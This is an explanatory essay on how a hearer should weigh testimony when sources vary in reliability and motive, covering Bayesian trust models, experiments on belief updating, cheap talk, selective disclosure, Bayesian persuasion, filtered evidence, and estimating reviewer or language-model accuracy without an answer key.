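Suppose a hearer starts with 10% belief in a claim and average trust of two thirds in its source, with the probability density of *x* proportional to *x*. The source then asserts the claim three times. With the usual shortcut, belief rises to 18% and then 21%, but falls to 19% after the third report, because average trust has by then dropped below one half and the hearer treats another assertion as evidence against the claim. A calculation that keeps all the reports together gives 18%, 25% and 31%. A learner therefore has to represent the claim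 and its author separately and remember how its conclusions about them depend on each other.

Merdes and colleagues point out that the joint calculation would require a real hearer to remember every report and recompute everything whenever another arrived. They also object that the hearer never really learns about reliability, because initial trust governs the final belief. This seems too harsh, since earlier reports do affect how much later ones change belief. In the example, the first assertion doubles the odds on the claim and the second multiplies them by only 1.5. But they are right that initial trust has a lasting influence. A hearer who begins with trust spread evenly from 0 to 1 learns nothing about the claim from this source, however often the source repeats it.

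### How people respond

Collins and colleagues tested whether people use a source's reliability to judge a claim, and also use the claim to judge the source's reliability. In one experiment, participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning that Michael had said it. Some read a claim such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", while others read a more ordinary one, that the best remedy was plenty to drink. For some participants Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and for others a drug addict. In a companion experiment, different people rated Michael's reliability before and after learning what he had said. The researchers recruited participants for these two experiments mostly through Lund University's mailing lists, then repeated the pair with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

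| What people rated | Participants | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| The claim (Lund) | 99 | +1.84 from a reliable source, −0.72 from an unreliable one |
| The claim (Mechanical Turk) | 79 | +2.23 from a reliable source, −1.73 from an unreliable one |
| The source (Lund) | 131 | +0.45 after an expected claim, −1.12 after an unexpected one |
| The source (Mechanical Turk) | 79 | +0.51 after an expected claim, −0.20 after an unexpected one |

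The last figure is too uncertain to count as an effect, since its plausible values range from −0.64 to +0.22. The other changes are all clear.

Another experiment tested 416 people without mentioning reliability. In each of five scenarios, a speaker made two claims. In one, participants imagined overhearing Michael give someone advice about coughs, and later he told them that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. On average across the scenarios, participants found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing if the first had been the expected kind. So people applied their impression of a speaker to a new claim without being prompted. A comparison with people who read only the second claims was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from expected claims raising trust and how much from unexpected ones lowering it.

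Collins and colleagues take the negative effect of unreliable sources as support for Olsson's model, since in Bovens and Hartmann's model an unreliable source should leave belief unchanged. But participants first read the claim with no source attached, and may have assumed it came from someone respectable. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove support they had already counted, which could also explain the effect. Rating a claim as "convincing" is also not quite the same as rating it as probably true.

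### Witnesses, copies and repetition

Suppose several witnesses independently assert the claim from the first example, each with a 50% chance of being reliable and *a* = 0.5. "Independently" means that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the ratios multiply.

| Witnesses who agree | Belief in the claim | Trust in the first witness |
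|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

Trust in the first witness falls after a surprising claim and recovers as other witnesses confirm it. It returns to its starting level with the third witness and rises above that level with the fourth. People seem to respond similarly. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants trusted a source less after an unlikely claim, then regained trust as further reports came in. Trust fell again when participants learned that the sources were partly dependent, for instance because they shared a background.

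If the second witness always repeats the first, the second report would be the same whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 25%. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, belief rises to about 32% instead of 50%. For a learner that reads the web, ten thousand pages with the same sentence could provide as much evidence as one report, ten thousand independent reports, or anything in between. To work out how much, the learner needs to know where the pages got the sentence, which the sentence itself usually doesn't reveal.

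Agreement between witnesses is the strongest evidence when they could have said many other things. If two independent witnesses, each with a 50% chance of being reliable, say that a coin landed heads, belief that it did rises from 50% to 90%. If the same two witnesses both say that ticket 1 won a lottery of 100 tickets, belief rises from 1% to 99%, because two people who were guessing would rarely name the same ticket. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. This reasoning fails if the witnesses have talked to each other, or if the same person paid both of them.

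Repeated reports from a single source can also strengthen belief. An unreliable instrument that gives random readings might not give the same reading twice, so a consistent instrument is more likely to be reliable. In the 10% example, a second positive reading from the same instrument raises belief to 36%, compared with 50% for a reading from a new one. Bovens and Hartmann proved that a second positive reading raises belief more if it comes from the same instrument when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half, meaning that the instrument is probably unreliable but would seldom give a positive reading by chance. In one of their cases, two positive readings from the same instrument raise belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while readings from two separate instruments raise it to 77%.

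This result depends on the unreliable instrument's reports being independent of one another. When a supplement company prints its slogan on a second page, the repetition is only a copy and adds no evidence. Bovens and Hartmann also found cases where a source says yes to two different questions and the second yes *lowers* confidence in the hypothesis that both answers support. If the source was already suspect and tends to say yes to everything, another yes is mostly evidence of that habit.

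### Trusting those who agree with you

In all these calculations, the hearer judges a source partly by whether its claims fit the hearer's existing beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the hearer will put less trust in the sources that could have corrected them.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested the strategy in simulations. An agent received ten reports on a yes-or-no question from a source of unknown quality, and revised both its belief and its trust after each one, using Olsson's model with the usual shortcut. It started with trust at about two thirds and no opinion on the question. Its final beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of an agent that kept its trust fixed, and they were slightly worse when the source was much better than chance. Merdes and colleagues repeated the simulations with a version of Bovens and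 Hartmann's model, with almost identical results. None of these agents could detect a consistent liar, because ten false reports that agree look just like ten true ones. An agent that trusts such a source a little at first therefore comes to trust it more.

The strategy can do more damage in a group. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated networks of 50 agents that received evidence from the world that was correct 66% of the time and told their neighbours what they had concluded. Agents that revised their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the revising agents split into two lasting camps, even though no agent had any motive to believe one thing rather than another. They split because agents on each side came to regard contrary reports as so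 unreliable that they counted them as evidence for their own view.

The problem remains even without the shortcut, because people may begin with different levels of trust. For example, two hearers both start at 50% on a claim, but one's average trust in the source is two thirds and the other's is one third. The source asserts the claim three times, and both hearers do the joint calculation correctly. The first ends at 80% and the second at 20%. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show more generally that people can move apart in this way even when their views on the question don't affect how they read the evidence.

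It can still be reasonable to think less of someone who reports an elephant in the street. Where possible, though, a hearer should compare a source's past claims with how things turned out, as one can with a pregnancy test. Without such a check, a report's agreement with the hearer's expectations is a useful guide to the source's reliability when those expectations have a sound basis. When Merdes and colleagues gave their agents the true frequency of "yes" answers as a starting belief, the agents using Olsson's model judged their sources better and coped better with sources that were usually wrong. Their beliefs about the question itself became only modestly more accurate. When "yes" was nearly always or almost never the right answer, the agents relied so heavily on that knowledge that they virtually ignored the reports.

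McGrew warns against using results like these to excuse confirmation bias, since a report can lower trust in a witness and still be a good reason to take the claim more seriously. Suppose the prince gave ice one chance in a thousand of existing, thought a traveller had a 50% chance of being reliable, and thought only one unreliable traveller in a hundred would invent such a story. One report should raise his probability of ice to 9% and lower his trust in the traveller to 9%, so he would be right to remain doubtful. If a second traveller, who had never met the first, then told him the same thing, his probability of ice should rise to 91% and his trust in the first traveller to 90%. But if the first report had led him to give the second traveller only a 9% chance of being reliable, his probability of ice would reach only 53%.

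## What changes when the writer chooses what to say and what to leave out?

The unreliable witness in Bovens and Hartmann's model speaks without regard to the truth. A supplement company, by contrast, usually knows how its trials came out when it decides what to publish, so what it says depends on both the truth and what it wants readers to do.

How much a reader can learn then depends on what the company can do. It may be free to say anything, because nobody can check. It may be able to withhold information but not to lie. Or it may have to publish whatever it finds, but be free to choose beforehand how to investigate. Economists have a model for each case and have tested all three in experiments with people.

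### Talk that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who has information and a receiver who must act without seeing it directly. Economists call the sender's messages cheap talk when sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check them. In the standard example, the supplement's true strength is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A doctor wants her estimate to match the true strength, and her loss is the square of her error. The company wants her estimate to exceed the true strength by a fixed amount *b*, and its loss is the square of the distance between her estimate and that target.

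Suppose *b* = 0.1. If the doctor believed every figure, a company with a strength of 0.5 would say 0.6. She knows this, so she subtracts 0.1. The company knows she will, so it says 0.7. Each correction leads to more exaggeration, so the doctor can't rely on any exact figure.

The doctor can trust a vaguer message. Suppose the company says only "weak" or "strong", with the line between them at 0.3. When the doctor hears "weak", she knows the strength is between 0 and 0.3 and guesses the middle, 0.15. When she hears "strong", she guesses 0.65. A company exactly on the line wants her to guess 0.4, which is halfway between the two guesses, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Companies below the line do better when she guesses 0.15, and companies above it do better when she guesses 0.65, so none of them gains by lying.

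The line has to be that low. If it were at 0.5, the guesses would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a company with a strength of 0.45, which wants a guess of 0.55, would say "strong". In general, a company on the line at *a* must want a guess halfway between *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2:

*a* + *b* = *a*/2 + 1/4, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

At *b* = 0.25 the line reaches 0 and "weak" no longer covers anything, so the doctor learns nothing at that bias or any larger one. With a smaller bias, more words fit. Each word's range has to be 4*b* wider than the range below it, so *n* words fit only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows two words, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven.

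The vagueness hurts the company as well. With two words, its average loss is about 0.041, but the loss would be only 0.01 if the company could commit to always telling the exact truth. Once it knows how strong a particular product is, however, it has a reason to misstate the figure slightly, and the doctor knows that.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tried a similar game in the laboratory. A sender learned a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher by a set amount. When that amount is 0.5, the theory allows complete honesty. When it is 4, the theory predicts that messages will be worthless and receivers will always choose 5.

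Messages became less informative as the distance grew, but never worthless. With a distance of 4, when senders said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases, probably because senders who had a 1 and wanted the receiver to choose 5 said "5". Under the game's payment formula, a receiver who believed that message and chose 5 would have earned about 70 points on average, while one who chose 3 would have earned about 80. So a receiver who allowed for the sender's incentive could still learn something from the exaggerated message.

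Cai and Wang could sort about 75% of their participants into types. Some senders always told the truth, and others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Some receivers believed everything, and others subtracted the exaggeration they expected. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that participants in Taiwan also conveyed more information than the theory predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports a similar pattern across 25 years of such experiments. Less information gets through as interests diverge, but senders add something to the true number instead of using vague categories, as the theory predicts they would.

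### Reading silence

When lying is impossible or too dangerous, a writer's main option is to leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to separate papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

Suppose an independent laboratory scores every supplement from 1 to 5, with all scores equally common, and gives the seller a certificate. The seller can print the certificate or leave it out, but can't forge one. Buyers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody printed a certificate, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by printing theirs. The remaining sellers would then average 2, so those with a 3 would print too. That would leave sellers with a 1 or 2, who average 1.5, so those with a 2 would also print. Only sellers with a 1 would leave the certificate out, so a buyer who sees no certificate should expect a 1.

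This chain, which economists call unravelling, breaks easily. Suppose half of all sellers never had a test, and buyers can't tell which. A missing certificate should then lower a buyer's estimate only from 3 to about 2.6, and sellers with scores of 1 or 2 can hide among the untested. The supplement company that ran five trials and describes one benefits in the same way, because few of its readers know about the other four.

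*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested disclosure with a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

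An earlier version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* blamed this failure by buyers for the lack of voluntary disclosure in real markets. A laboratory game can't quite establish that, since a real seller may be silent because it has nothing to disclose. The game does show that people misread silence even in a simple setting, and that senders take advantage of it.

### An honest investigation with a chosen result

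A writer who never lies and never hides a result can still steer a reader. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she will convict if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which questions to ask an expert, but he must report the result honestly. The judge knows what he chose.

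With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict only the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge works out that such a result means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

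The prosecutor hasn't deceived her. Her beliefs are right on average, since 60 cases at 50% and 40 cases at 0% average out to 30%. Bayes' rule fixes that average but, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, puts no other limit on her beliefs. Yet the investigation is useless to her, because she decides 70 cases correctly with it and would have decided 70 correctly by acquitting everyone. A supplement company could do something similar, even while publishing every result, by choosing a measure of success so generous that a good product always passes and a useless one often does.

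The calculation works only if the judge knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the scheme above, half of the convicted were guilty and none of the acquitted were, so 20% of defendants were guilty. If the earlier investigations were perfect, 40% were guilty, so he can't tell from the conviction rate alone how many defendants were guilty.

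Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which senders could commit to a reporting plan in advance. Senders worked out how to exploit commitment, and receivers how to respond. When a receiver was harder to convince, senders gave more information, as the theory predicts. Commitment made messages more informative when senders could otherwise lie, and less informative when they couldn't. The decrease is expected, because a sender who can neither lie nor commit is under pressure to reveal everything, while one who chooses the plan beforehand can decide to reveal less. However, senders conveyed more than the theory predicts when receivers could verify the information, and less when they couldn't.

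### Four heads

In these models, a sophisticated reader knows the writer's options and incentives and can work out the writer's rule for choosing what to say. Ordinary readers often have to guess the rule, and an example with a coin shows how much their conclusions depend on that guess.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 80% of the time. Someone who never lies flips it out of sight and reports four heads. Each head is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely with the biased coin, so if there were only four flips, the odds are 1.6⁴, or about 6.6 to 1, in favour of bias. But if the listener knows that there were ten flips and that the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other six must have been tails. Each tail is only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely with the biased coin, and multiplying 6.6 by 0.4⁶ gives odds of about 1 to 37, so the same report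 is now strong evidence that the coin is fair.

| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the coin is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped four times and reported everything | 6.6 to 1 for bias | 87% |
| Flipped ten times and reports four heads whenever there are at least four | 1.2 to 1 for bias | 55% |
| Flipped ten times and reported every head | 37 to 1 for fairness | 3% |

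If the reader knows that the speaker reports only heads, but thinks four flips and ten flips are equally likely, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1 in favor of bias.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the general rule that when someone says the fourth coin flip came up heads, the reader should update on the fact that a speaker who follows a particular procedure said so, and not on the flip alone. Yudkowsky compares this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. What the contestant should do after seeing the empty room depends on how the host chose the door. If he always opens an empty room, she should switch to the remaining door. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should keep her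 original choice.

The supplement company's trials work the same way. Suppose each trial is as accurate as the disinterested laboratory, which reported success for 80% of working supplements and 10% of useless ones. The ratio is 8, so a single success would again raise a reader's belief from 20% to 67%. Now suppose the reader knows that the company ran five trials and would have published any success. A working supplement would almost certainly produce at least one success, but a useless supplement would also do so 41% of the time. The ratio drops to 2.4, and her belief rises only to 38%. If she then learns that the other four trials failed, her belief should fall below 1%.

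Readers who misjudge how a writer selects facts can reach badly wrong conclusions from true statements alone. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about 100 tails. If you wrongly think a reporter is impartial, they can convince you that the coin favours tails by reporting only those 100 flips.

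Davis worries less about one selective reporter, who would stand out among many, than about honest people who all leave out the same things. In his model, people in a town controlled by one political faction face punishment if they report more than one fact that suits the other side for every three that suit their own. Each of them tells the truth, but adding more of them doesn't remove the slant. As a partial remedy, he suggests that writers say openly what they leave out so that readers can correct for it.

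Even this correction has limits, because a reader can't consider every rule the speaker might be following. The ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, and for each one the speaker could mention any of 1,024 sets of flips, including none. The number of possible reporting rules therefore has more than 3,000 digits. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that the difficulty is one of principle. No reasoner that a computer could run can both stay open to a wide enough range of things an honest speaker might say and keep all its beliefs logically consistent. Consistency would require knowing in advance what follows from everything the reasoner might believe. Real readers therefore have to work with a few plausible rules, which may not include the right one.

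Dismissing everything that comes from an interested party would be just as bad. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as a reason to ignore whatever one dislikes. If you have followed a dispute for years, you already know your own side's best points, so you learn nothing new when an opponent leaves them out, and the opponent's facts still count. He also thinks two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer, because each has a reason to reveal what the other hides. But that works best for questions with two sides. Nobody earns money by proving that a supplement does nothing, so its maker may be the only advocate readers hear.

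### When an argument can replace trust

An earlier section described how a mathematician's proof can convince an audience that doesn't take her word for it. Yudkowsky develops this idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) by comparing Barry, a famous geologist, with Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If each makes a surprising statement about rocks, a listener should trust Barry more. But if both then give full technical arguments, and the listener can follow them and confirms the references, Barry has at most a minor advantage.

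The reasoning uses a chain of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts:

truth → quality of the arguments → what experts believe

A listener who knows only what an expert believes has to infer from that belief how good the arguments are, and from that whether the claim is true. Once the listener knows the arguments, the expert's opinion adds nothing more. Statisticians say that the arguments "screen off" the expert's opinion. In Yudkowsky's example, a pavement is slippery only 9% of the time at night, because the sprinkler runs for just 10% of the night. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%, whether or not it is night.

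A learner that could always do this would hardly need to know about authors, but the middle link stands for all the relevant arguments, and a motivated writer shows only some of them. Suppose the speaker with the coin has filmed the flips and shows you the four heads. You no longer need to trust the speaker about those four flips, but the ratio could still be anywhere between 6.6 to 1 for bias and 37 to 1 for fairness, depending on how and why the speaker picked those clips. The author's motive therefore matters again, even though all the evidence shown is genuine.

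Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that hearing the evidence the authority did consider doesn't remove this advantage. A valid mathematical proof is safer than an argument from trials, because nothing its author left out could make it invalid, whereas another trial could always defeat the latter.

### What people do with missing evidence

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for selection when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers, each of which could be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the opposite side only if there were fewer than three of these.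 Participants couldn't start until they had correctly answered questions about this rule.

In one round, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so they were 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. The 74 participants in this group answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 people had the same information, except that they saw "70" in place of each missing number, and they answered just under 110 on average.

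Few people made a partial correction. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or averaged the numbers on the screen without any correction.

Enke's further experiments suggest that participants failed because the missing numbers never occurred to them, not because the correction was too hard. A hint on the screen to remember the unseen numbers cut the error by about half. In another experiment every missing number was a 70, so the correction was easy, and Enke varied only the visible numbers. When these were all 130, the typical participant made no error. When they were awkward figures such as 104 and 148, people forgot the missing 70s more often, apparently because the sums took up their attention. Feedback after each round didn't help, whereas Jin and colleagues found that repeated feedback made people more suspicious when a score was withheld. One possible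 reason for the difference is that a withheld score is a single, obvious gap, while Enke's participants had plenty of numbers in front of them.

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found the same neglect in an investment game where participants could learn from others' outcomes. It was more harmful when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because sophisticated investors turn down more bad projects, which leaves fewer failures to see.

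### Declaring an interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that making people declare their motives can make things worse, even though it seems a sensible remedy when readers overlook those motives. In their experiment, as described in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers told other participants what they thought a jar of coins was worth. Those participants earned more the closer their guesses were to its real value. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the participants guessed too high.

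Cain and colleagues found that disclosing a conflict of interest can go wrong in two ways. People generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the bias. And advisers who have disclosed a conflict may exaggerate more, partly to offset the discounting they expect and partly because they feel they have given fair warning. The same researchers examined both motives again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

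Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose the jar holds $18. Without disclosure, the adviser says $21, and the listener takes off $1 and guesses $20. With disclosure, the adviser says $25, and the listener takes off $4 and guesses $21. Disclosure made her much more suspicious, but her guess ended up further from the truth because the adviser's figure rose by more than her discount did.

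Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. That objection is reasonable, but experiments with a jar of coins are also quite unlike a visit to a doctor's office.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law barely changed the average payment from drug companies to prescribers, but the companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting of payments, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more than that.

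### Writers who learn from their readers

The advisers with the coin jar changed what they said because they expected listeners to discount it, and the cheap-talk company went from 0.6 to 0.7 for the same reason. In theory, senders and listeners keep adjusting to each other until exact figures mean nothing, but people seem to stop after a few steps. Lafky, Lai and Lim describe models that start from a sender who tells the truth. The next type of sender exploits listeners who believe the truthful one, the next type of listener corrects for that, and so on. After a few steps, the messages still keep some of the original honesty. Cai and Wang's mix of truth-tellers, exaggerators, believers and subtractors is consistent with these models.

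Exaggeration persists even if only a few readers are credulous. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* adds honest senders or naive receivers to Crawford and Sobel's model, and finds that messages become inflated but stay detailed. One application is grade inflation. If every teacher raises marks by one grade, an employer who knows this can still tell a good student from a poor one, but one who doesn't hires the wrong people.

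The experiments had different results over time. Cai and Wang saw no clear change in 31 rounds. Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a game with two competing senders, whose preferences the receiver didn't know, and exaggeration increased until communication broke down. The difference in design may explain the results, because Cai and Wang's receivers knew how far the sender wanted to push them and could subtract that amount, while Minozzi and Woon's receivers had no fixed amount to subtract.

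Writers' choices about what to say are a problem for any learner that works out from past texts which signs to trust. Suppose the words "clinically tested" have appeared on the pages of 60% of supplements that work and 20% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who thinks a supplement has a 20% chance of working should raise that to 43% when she sees the words. But once sellers see that the words bring in customers, those with useless products add them too. When 60% of useless supplements carry the words, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. If she keeps using the old ratio, she will still go to 43%.

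A label like "clinically tested" keeps its value as evidence only if it is harder or riskier to display when the claim is false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from claims anyone can make without consequence to evidence no one can forge. In between, lying is possible but has a downside for the liar. A fine for false advertising would make the label more expensive for a seller with no trial. It wouldn't affect a company with five trials and one success, because that company can truthfully print the words.

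## Can truth and motive be told apart from the reports alone?

To know how much more often "clinically tested" appears on the pages of supplements that work than on the pages of those that don't, someone must already know which supplements work. A learner that has only the pages would have to estimate at the same time, from the same text, which supplements work and which sellers tell the truth.

Suppose 90 of 100 reviews praise a supplement. The supplement may work, and 90 honest customers noticed, or it may do nothing, and the seller paid 90 people to praise it. Both explanations fit the count, and a thousand more reviews from the same mix wouldn't show which is right. A quantity is identifiable if enough data could in principle determine its value. From the count alone, neither the supplement's quality nor the reviewers' honesty is identifiable, because a change in one can offset a change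 in the other. Real reviews offer other clues, such as identical wording, but a seller who knows about a clue can remove it.

### Swapping every answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied a medical version of this problem, in which several observers record facts about patients, all of them make mistakes, and nobody has the correct answers. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes the simplest version of Dawid and Skene's model, in which each source answers yes-or-no questions with an unknown accuracy *p*, the probability of giving the right answer, and makes errors independently of the other sources.

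Now swap every true answer, and replace each accuracy *p* with 1 − *p*. If a supplement works and Ann is 90% accurate, she says "yes" with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't work and she is 10% accurate, she gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, and so again says "yes" with a probability of 90%. The same holds for every source and every question, so the two versions predict exactly the same data. (If the model includes the share of supplements that work, that share has to swap too. A reader who already knew that most supplements fail could use this to choose between the versions.)

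Apart from the swap, agreement reveals a surprising amount. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that with three independent sources, models of this kind are usually identifiable "up to label swapping". For yes-or-no questions the calculation is short. Let *s* = 2*p* − 1, so that *s* is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one that is always wrong. Two sources agree with probability (1 + *s*₁*s*₂)/2. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. Then *s*₁*s*₂ = 0.48, *s*₁*s*₃ = 0.32 and *s*₂*s*₃ = 0.24, so

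*s*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The first source's *s* is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, which means it is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and we can't tell which, however many more questions we ask.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The usual way to fit the model is to alternate between guessing the answers and guessing the accuracies. In this example, five invented reviewers say whether each of six supplements works.

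| Reviewer | A | B | C | D | E | F | First accuracy | Second | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Bob | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Cath | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Dev | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| Eve | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | 67% | 55% | 50% |

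1. Take the majority answer for each supplement. This gives yes, no, yes, no, yes, yes.
2. Score the reviewers against these answers. Ann and Bob match five of the six, and the others match four.
3. Use the scores to reconsider each answer, starting from even odds. Ann is right five times as often as she is wrong, so her answer multiplies the odds by 5, while Cath's multiplies them by 2. On supplement F, the three who say "yes" contribute 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the two who say "no" contribute 5 × 5 = 25. The probability that F works is 8/33, or 24%, although most reviewers said it did.
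4. Score the reviewers again, counting each answer by its probability of being right. Ann rises to 93% and Cath falls to 55%.
5. Repeat until the numbers stop changing. F's chance of working drops below 1% in the next round, and the method ends up treating Ann and Bob as perfect and the others as guessers.

Starting from the opposite of every majority answer would lead to the mirror image, in which Ann and Bob are always wrong and F works. That fits the table equally well. Starting from the majority answers selects one of these two solutions by assuming that the reviewers are, on the whole, better than chance. Shah and Zhou list three assumptions that researchers use to make this choice: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one named source is right at least half the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the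 model to language models that act as judges, and chooses between the two solutions by agreement with the majority.

This is reasonable for doctors filling in charts, but less so when a seller may have paid most of the reviewers. A reviewer who praises everything is right about every good product and wrong about every bad one, and a single accuracy figure can't capture that difference. Shah and Zhou also describe a version with two accuracies per source, one for each true answer, but it requires both to be at least 50%, so it excludes a reviewer who is always wrong about bad products.

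The method also depends on Ann and Bob answering independently. It treats their identical answers as a sign that both are excellent, but Bob might have copied Ann.

### A slant that everyone shares

Suppose reviewers score a supplement out of 100, and each score is the sum of the true quality, a slant that all the reviewers share, and an individual error. If individual errors are typically 10 points, averaging 100 scores reduces their effect to 1 point, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.1. Averaging does not reduce a shared slant of 15 points. Unbiased reviewers scoring a supplement that was 15 points better would produce the same scores.

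Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version for language models that judge whether each item belongs to a class. They allow the models' errors to depend on each other in any way, since models share training text and methods. The reports might then follow the same pattern for members and non-members, in which case they are consistent with any share of members from 0% to 100%. Assuming that members get at least as many positive reports as non-members doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also show that any method that always gives a range for this share, and is right 95% of the time whatever the truth, must give the full range of 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

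Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models and finds that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) finds that 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Voting can still help when models make different mistakes, but *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that when every model agrees on the same wrong answer, no measure of agreement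 can detect the error.

### Truth discovery on the web

Researchers use the term "truth discovery" for estimating the truth of claims and the accuracy of their sources together. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach to 2.8 billion simple claims, such as people's nationalities, that programs at Google had extracted from web pages. The method rated a page as accurate if its claims were probably true, and a claim as probably true if accurate pages stated it. It started by assuming that every page was 80% accurate, then alternately updated the two estimates.

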